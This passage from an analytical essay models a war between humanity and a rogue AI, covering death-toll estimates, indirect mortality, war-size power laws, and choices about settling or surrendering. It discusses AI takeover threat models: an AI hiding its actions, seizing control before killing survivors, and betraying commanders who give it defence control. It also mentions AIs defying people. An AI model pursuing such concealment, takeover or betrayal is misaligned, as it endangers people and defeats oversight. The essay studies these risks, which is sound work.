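Greenblatt's other reply was that the AIs in AI 2027 gain power gradually, and mass killing at any earlier stage would have provoked a stronger response. By the time they could kill nearly everyone safely, they had little need to. He also questioned the "marginal returns to death", meaning how much more an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. The gain might be very small if killing the first 30% had already broken organised resistance. This reasoning is strongest for an AI that is still hidden, because in open conflict the response has already begun and the AI has less to lose by provoking people.

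More AIs could also mean more deaths. Greenblatt argues that if many rogue AIs are in different situations, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass killing, even if most would not. Christiano's main worry in 2023 was a war between powerful AIs. Delaying industrial growth by a few days would hardly matter to a civilisation, but it could decide a war between close rivals, so neither might slow down to protect the people in the way. Soares didn't expect such drawn-out fights because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If so, AI might be only moderately superhuman for a short time.

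### Few deaths or almost everyone

In a reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects superintelligent AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin's three probabilities, unlike Greenblatt's figures, are not conditional on a takeover.

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in something like a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

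He adds that, given a takeover, about 89% of people die in expectation. He doesn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed by treating the first two rows as the takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the second:

(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

If Levin got the figure that way, he leaves out takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people. Greenblatt includes them, so this difference may explain part of the gap between 89% and 50%. If 10 of the 63 points in Levin's last row were such takeovers, his average would fall to 33/47, or about 70%.

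His first argument is that people would fight back. If they saw the oceans starting to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin thinks an AI would kill billions and spare the rest only if it cared just enough to avoid exterminating people but too little to avoid killing billions by accident. But an AI could do this without such finely balanced preferences, because sparing people would be harder at some times than at others. It might kill billions when they threatened its victory, then leave the survivors alone once they were harmless and keeping them alive took few resources.

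Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. This is a good reason to expect a sharp rise in deaths if the power grid, medicine and armed forces all failed together, but a weaker reason to expect nearly everyone to die. When hospitals fail, the death rate rises towards the rate for the untreated disease, which is rarely close to 100%. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, who had no effective medicine. When an army loses, the number of civilians killed depends on the winner's goals.

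His third argument compares AI catastrophes to air crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers, because that happens only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. He thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill around half of humanity. But unlike passengers, who are all in one aircraft and hit the ground at the same moment, people are spread over a planet, and the great wars and plagues of the past have killed very different shares of the population from place to place.

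The comparison also depends on how quickly AI improves. If an AI soon has far more power than it needs to kill everyone, it will spend little time in the narrow range where it can do enormous damage and still lose. But a moderately superhuman AI is in or near that range by definition, so Levin's argument is weakest for this kind of AI.

Finally, he doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against future galaxies. He argues that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating or malicious persona, and that a stronger AI might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. The Hugging Face agents don't fit this well, because they seem to have been trying to pass a test. Irrationality would also make an AI worse at winning a war, though it could still kill many people before it lost.

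### Whether an AI could cause extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's paper on countering a rogue AI, led the work. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

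The team considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that even using all the world's nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction from the other two, but thought that causing it either way would be immensely difficult and that it could not happen by accident. Even a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

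Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to go on hunting survivors after society collapsed

A moderately superhuman AI in an open conflict would have trouble with the last two, because people would already know about it and it would probably still depend on them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI is currently unlikely to cause extinction by itself but could still cause considerable devastation.

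The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. A conqueror can break resistance without killing all its opponents. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or 0.01%. Once in control, an AI would have as long as it liked to kill the survivors. The paper also argues that a superintelligence might use methods RAND never considered.

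The 0.01% understates how strongly the Dutch case supports this warning. During the occupation that followed, the Nazis murdered over 100,000 Dutch Jews, about three quarters of the country's Jewish population. Surrender kept deaths in the fighting low but left people defenceless against the occupiers. For a moderately superhuman AI, RAND's findings are good evidence against quick extinction during the war. They are much weaker evidence about the decades after an AI victory, when the AI might no longer need people and might be far more capable.

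### Deaths when the AI is only moderately superhuman

The estimates leave large gaps when set against the six endings.

| Ending | Likely deaths |
|---|---|
| Quick human victory | Fewer than ten million, by definition |
| Costly human victory | No published estimate; the Second World War's share of the world population would now be roughly 250 million |
| Stalemate | No published estimate |
| Settlement | No published estimate; depends mostly on how much fighting comes first |
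| AI victory with survivors | About 35% of people on average, according to Greenblatt |
| Extinction | Everyone |

Greenblatt's 35% and his overall 50% cover AIs of every strength, so both are probably too low for a moderately superhuman AI that wins. If, for example, the takeover itself killed 50% of people on average instead of 25%, with the same 5% chance of extinction, the reconstruction above would give total deaths of about 67%.

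On Soares's view, an indifferent AI that still needed workers might leave many people alive after the war, but only until robots could replace them. If his argument and RAND's findings are both right, extinction would probably come late, giving people time to resist or bargain. Levin could accept that a moderately superhuman AI might kill an intermediate share of humanity and still expect nearly everyone to die once it or a successor grew stronger. Christiano's view gives people the best long-run chance of survival, because an AI that cared about them even slightly might stop killing once it judged itself safe.

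A weaker AI could kill more people when it won and still be less dangerous overall, because it would win less often. Suppose a moderately superhuman AI wins 20% of its wars and kills 70% of people when it does, while a much stronger one wins 90% and kills 40%. If human victories cost 3% of the population, the average death toll is

(0.2 × 70%) + (0.8 × 3%) = 16.4%

for the weaker AI and 36.3% for the stronger one. These numbers are invented, and the 3% is the least certain of them, because it depends on how long the war lasts and what happens to supplies of food, power and medicine.

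## How harm builds up in a long conflict

Most harms of war grow with time, but they grow in different ways, and some are much easier to recover from than others.

| Harm | How it builds up | Whether people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in fighting | With the number and scale of attacks, often in bursts | No |
| Indirect deaths | Faster as stocks of food, medicine and spare parts run out, and they continue after the fighting | No, though aid can prevent many of them |
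| Lost output | Deepens for about four years in an average human war | Mostly, within about twelve years |
| Damage to institutions | As governments take emergency powers and lose experienced staff | Sometimes, and slowly |
| Riskier choices | As people become more desperate | Only if the choice leaves them able to undo it |

### Deaths from hunger and disease

In most modern wars, disease and hunger kill more people than weapons do. Small Arms Survey's *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008) estimated both direct deaths, which are caused by violence, and indirect deaths, which are all other deaths above the number expected in peacetime. In most conflicts since the early 1990s with good data, it found between 3 and 15 indirect deaths for every direct one. It suggests four as a reasonable average.

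| Conflict | Indirect deaths per direct death | Share of the population killed each year by either |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | Fewer than 1 | 0.33% |
| Darfur, 2003–05 | 2.3 | 0.73% |
| Iraq, 2003–07 | 3.0 | 0.25% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1998–2002 | 9.0 | 1.3% |
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 15.7 | 1.1% |

Kosovo had few indirect deaths because its people had decent health care before the war, aid reached refugees quickly and the fighting was brief. In a war with an AI, people in rich countries would also start out healthy. But their hospitals, water and food depend on electricity and computers, and if the whole world were at war, there would be nobody outside the war to send aid.

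*Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* (Jawad, Hone and colleagues, 2020) compared death rates in 193 countries between 1990 and 2017 and found a much lower ratio. Each battle death was associated with about 1.8 extra civilian deaths a year later (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.0). The paper still attributes 29.4 million civilian deaths to wars over the period, about 21 million of them from infections, malnutrition and complications around childbirth.

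The two ratios probably differ partly because researchers tend to survey mortality in the worst emergencies, while Jawad and colleagues, who also warn that smoothing in their health data may hide sudden jumps in deaths, averaged over all conflicts. The surveys are weak in another way, because researchers have to guess the normal death rate. In two regions of southern Sudan, researchers compared an estimated 0.58 deaths per 10,000 people a day with an assumed normal rate of 0.5. If the normal rate had been 0.58, their estimate of roughly 88,000 excess deaths would fall to zero.

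*How Death Outlives War* (Savell 2023) estimates that 4.5 to 4.7 million people have died in the post-9/11 war zones, 3.6 to 3.8 million of them from indirect causes. That is again about four indirect deaths for each direct one, probably because the estimate uses the same multiplier, so it isn't much of an independent check.

If a war with an AI killed 50 million people directly, a ratio of 1.8 indirect deaths to each direct death would add 90 million deaths, a ratio of four would add 200 million, and a ratio of 15 would add 750 million. The true figure could fall outside this range. An AI that attacked power stations rather than people might cause very few direct deaths but an enormous number of indirect ones. If it used an engineered disease as a weapon, most of the deaths from disease would be direct.

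Jawad and colleagues found that civilian deaths depended more on the intensity of the fighting than on whether the fighters were governments or other armed groups. This is some reason to expect a similar pattern when one side is an AI, at least if the AI damages the same services.

Indirect deaths can also continue long after a peace agreement. Of the 5.4 million excess deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1998 and 2007, 2.1 million came after the war formally ended in 2002. Across all countries, Jawad and colleagues could detect higher death rates for only about two years after a war ended, though they can't rule out a longer effect.

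### Long power cuts

The best-studied long power cut in a fairly rich place followed Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018) and found that the average household went 84 days without electricity in the rest of that year. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths over the same period, with a range of about 800 to 8,500, and attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

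That is about 0.14% of Puerto Rico's population in a little over three months, or 0.5% a year if deaths had continued at the same rate. Some of those deaths came from the storm and flooding, so the power cut alone killed fewer. But the mainland United States sent fuel, food and generators, and some of the sick could leave the island. In a worldwide war, there might be no unaffected region to send supplies or take in the sick.

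Nobody has measured what a year without power would do to a whole country. The claim that it would kill 90% of Americans comes from a 2008 congressional hearing, where a member of Congress cited a novel and the head of a government commission said the novel's figure was about right. Puerto Rico's experience doesn't support a number that high, but it doesn't rule out a very large death toll, because deaths could rise steeply once food and clean water ran out.

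### Lost output and weaker institutions

In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied 60 economies between 1870 and 2023. They measured each war's intensity by its casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a share of the population of the country where the fighting took place. In a war with casualties of 2%, which they treat as average, that country's output is nearly 10% below its earlier trend after four years. It is still about 5% below after eight years and takes about twelve to recover. If the loss grows and shrinks evenly between those points, it adds up to 60% of one year's output, or an average of 5% a year for twelve years.

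Half of the wars lasted two years or less, so most of the loss came after the fighting. Wars longer than three years did not follow a systematically different path from shorter ones. But length still matters, because the casualty figures cover the whole war and casualties have more time to accumulate in a longer one.

To apply these figures to a worse war, suppose that 5% of a country's people died, a fifth of them in the fighting, and that three people were wounded for each one killed in the fighting. Casualties would then be 4% of the population, twice the average, and output might fall by about 20%. If all of the 5% died in the fighting, casualties would be 20% and the same method would predict the loss of the entire economy, so the pattern can't hold that far. In an earlier draft limited to large wars between states, Federle and colleagues estimated that output fell by 30%.

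Countries that sent soldiers to fight elsewhere lost no output on average, and close trading partners of the country where the war was fought lost about 2%. These countries can later sell machinery and lend money to the damaged country. A war with an AI might leave few countries undamaged, in which case rebuilding would take longer than twelve years. If people still had automated factories that they trusted, they might rebuild faster.

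War also weakened media freedom, independent courts and fair elections in the countries where it was fought, and the declines persisted. In a war with an AI, governments would have another reason to control the media and the internet, because the AI could use both. Some of those controls might stay in place long after the last copy of the AI was gone.

### How large a war can become

Averages can mislead because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. Several researchers have found that deaths in battle roughly follow a *power law*, in which the chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to

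x^(−(α − 1)).

Estimates of α range from 1.35 to 1.74. At a typical value of 1.6, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about a quarter as common, since 10^0.6 ≈ 4. Wars therefore have no typical size at which they stop growing.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used a power law to estimate that a war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If a new war starts every two years, there would be about 39 between 2022 and 2100. The chance that at least one is twice as deadly as the Second World War would be 1 − 0.995^39, or about 18%, and the chance that at least one kills everyone would be about 1.2%.

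Those numbers depend on a few very large wars. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) found in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* that other curves fit the same data about as well, and some imply far fewer enormous wars. A power law with α below 2 also implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because the population is finite. A war might end long before everyone was dead because too few people were left to fight it.

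Death tolls can follow a power law if total deaths grow exponentially during a war and the war has a constant chance of ending. If total deaths grow at a rate g and the chance that the war is still going after t years is e^(−ht), the chance of at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−h/g). For example, if a war has a 30% chance of ending each year, h is about 0.36. To match α = 1.6, g must be about 0.59, so total deaths grow by about 80% a year. This is only one possible explanation for the pattern, but it shows how a war that is slow to end can become far deadlier than most.

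Braumoeller's probabilities describe wars fought by states, whose governments run out of money and whose voters turn against the war. An AI would have no voters, so these probabilities don't apply to a war with one. It is more reasonable to apply the warning that the worst case could be many times worse than the average one.

### A simple model of the war's length

To see how duration affects both the winner and the death toll, suppose humans have a 20% chance of winning in any year and the AI has a 10% chance. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 30% chance that the war ends each year, so humans win

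0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) ≈ 67%

of the time, and the average length is 1 / 0.30, or 3.3 years. If 2% of the people still alive die each year, the war kills about 6% of the population on average. A rate of 2% is higher than in any of the conflicts in the earlier table and about four times the world's average during the Second World War.

Some of these wars last much longer than the average. About one in six is still going after five years, by which time nearly 10% of people have died.

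The AI's chance of winning in a given year may also change during the war. If the AI is building robots and factories, that chance might grow by half each year, from 10% to 15% and then 22.5%. If it is using up chips it can't replace, the chance might halve each year.

| AI's yearly chance of winning | Humans win | Average length | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 67% | 3.3 years | 6% |
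| Grows by half each year | 51% | 2.6 years | 5% |
| Halves each year | 84% | 4.2 years | 8% |

The war that gives humans the best odds is also the longest and kills the most people before it ends. An AI that is slowly running out of parts may be unable to win, but it could still take years to defeat. The last column doesn't count people the AI kills after winning, so the war in the second row would probably kill the most people overall.

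The death rate might also change. If it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each year as supplies run out, the average toll is about 9%, even though the first-year rate is half that in the previous example.

### Riskier choices under pressure

A government that is losing a war might hand decisions to an AI that it would not trust in peacetime. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) suggests that this could happen in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a direct war between great powers. Making an AI reliable takes time and money, and the safeguards might make it slower or less independent. In a long war, commanders may decide they can't wait.

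They may also give the AI more to do. A state that has been fighting for years can run short of officials to manage intelligence and supplies. An AI that replaces them might receive secret information and permission to act without human approval. If it has goals of its own, both would help it pursue them. Kempkey and colleagues add that inspectors might not learn of a problem inside a war zone or be able to prove that an AI had caused it. Even if they did both, they might have no safe way to reach the machines and shut them down.

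War could instead make people more careful, as Kempkey and colleagues point out. A commander may lose a battle because weapons behave unpredictably, and might prefer an older system that works. If developers learn to make AIs reliable with little effort, nobody will gain much by skipping that work. It is also unclear whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition already creates. Kempkey and colleagues call their argument about war the most speculative part of their paper and don't put probabilities on it. It also assumes that the countries and armed groups involved can get highly capable AI.

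Both arguments would be stronger in a war against a rogue AI. People fighting for survival would accept large risks, but they would also have just seen what an unreliable AI can do. They seem more likely to be cautious early on, while they still think they can win without the gamble.

The model shows why the gamble could be tempting. Suppose giving a less reliable AI control of the defences raises humanity's yearly chance of victory from 20% to 30%, but adds a 5% yearly chance that this AI turns on people and they lose. The total chance of defeat is then 15% a year. Humans still win 67% of wars (30/45), but the average war lasts 2.2 years instead of 3.3 and kills about 4% of people instead of 6%.

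If the chance of betrayal is 10% a year instead, humans win only 60% of the wars. Commanders would have no reliable way to tell 5% from 10%, because a disloyal AI might behave perfectly until it betrayed them, but they would see people dying every day they waited.

### Settling early or fighting on

Humans might do better to accept poor terms early than to fight on and face worse ones. This example again assumes that the AI's yearly chance of winning grows by half each year. It also assumes that each year of fighting destroys 5% of what the two sides are competing for, and that humans get nothing if they lose. The last column shows the bargaining range for humans' share.

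| Start of year | AI's chance of winning that year | Humans' chance of winning eventually | Humans' share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 51% | 46–58% |
| 2 | 15% | 45% | 41–52% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 38% | 35–45% |
| 4 | 34% | 32% | 30–38% |
| 5 | 51% | 26% | 25–31% |

Humans should reject an offer of 40% in the first year but accept it in the third. By the fifth, the AI would no longer make it. The total being divided also shrinks each year. But if the AI's chance stayed at 10%, humans should hold out every year for at least 57% of what remained. If it were falling, they could expect better terms by waiting.

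This assumes the AI keeps its word. If a broken deal leaves humans with nothing, even the best settlement in each row is worth accepting only if humans are at least 79% sure it will hold. The commitment problem would make it hard to be that sure if the AI was growing stronger. A truce might also let the AI build factories that humans would otherwise have bombed.

Both outcomes have happened before. In 1938, under pressure from Britain and France, Czechoslovakia gave Germany its border regions, including its main fortifications. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands within six months. Finland gave the Soviet Union about a tenth of its territory in 1940, after three and a half months of war. The two countries were at war again the following year, but Finland made peace on harsh terms in 1944 and remained independent.

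Which resources humans gave up could therefore matter more than how much they gave up. They might be safer with a third of the world's resources, including most of the chip factories and power stations, than with half if the AI held most of those facilities. They would also need a way to check that the AI was not secretly building replacements.

An outright surrender would be harder to justify. Greenblatt's estimates imply that the winner's later industrial expansion alone kills about 30% of people on average. If that expansion follows any AI victory, surrender would lead to the same death toll. In the model with steady odds, fighting kills 6% of people and the one-third chance of defeat adds 9%, for a total of about 16% after rounding. Surrender would lead to fewer deaths than fighting only if humans' chance of winning fell below about 16%. Someone who expects the AI to spare nearly everyone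 would instead conclude that surrender leads to fewer deaths.

Leaders may not weigh these choices well. A president who expects to lose office, or worse, after accepting bad peace terms has a personal reason to keep fighting. Many people would also find it hard to bargain with something that had killed their families.

### What a costly victory would leave behind

If a war killed 6% of the world's people before humans won, about 500 million would be dead. More would die in the following years wherever clean water and medical care were slow to return. Economic output might take well over a decade to recover. Humans would cause some of the damage themselves, for example by shutting down networks or power grids.

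The survivors would also have to decide what to do with the AIs that had fought for them. These AIs might control weapons and supply systems that too few people still knew how to run. Switching them off would slow recovery, but if governments kept them running, the next takeover might start inside the armed forces.

People would still know how to build AI, and a few hidden copies of the defeated one might survive. Humans might therefore have to win more than once. If they face ten separate attempts and each has a 10% chance of defeating them, their chance of surviving them all is

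0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the risk is the same for every attempt but unknown, and equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the average is still 10% but the chance of surviving all ten is 55%. Each success would then be evidence that the risk is low.

The aftermath of each attempt matters more. If people repair their defences and learn enough to halve the risk each time, they have an 81% chance of surviving all ten. If each war leaves them poorer and worse governed, so that the risk grows by a fifth each time, their chance is 4%.
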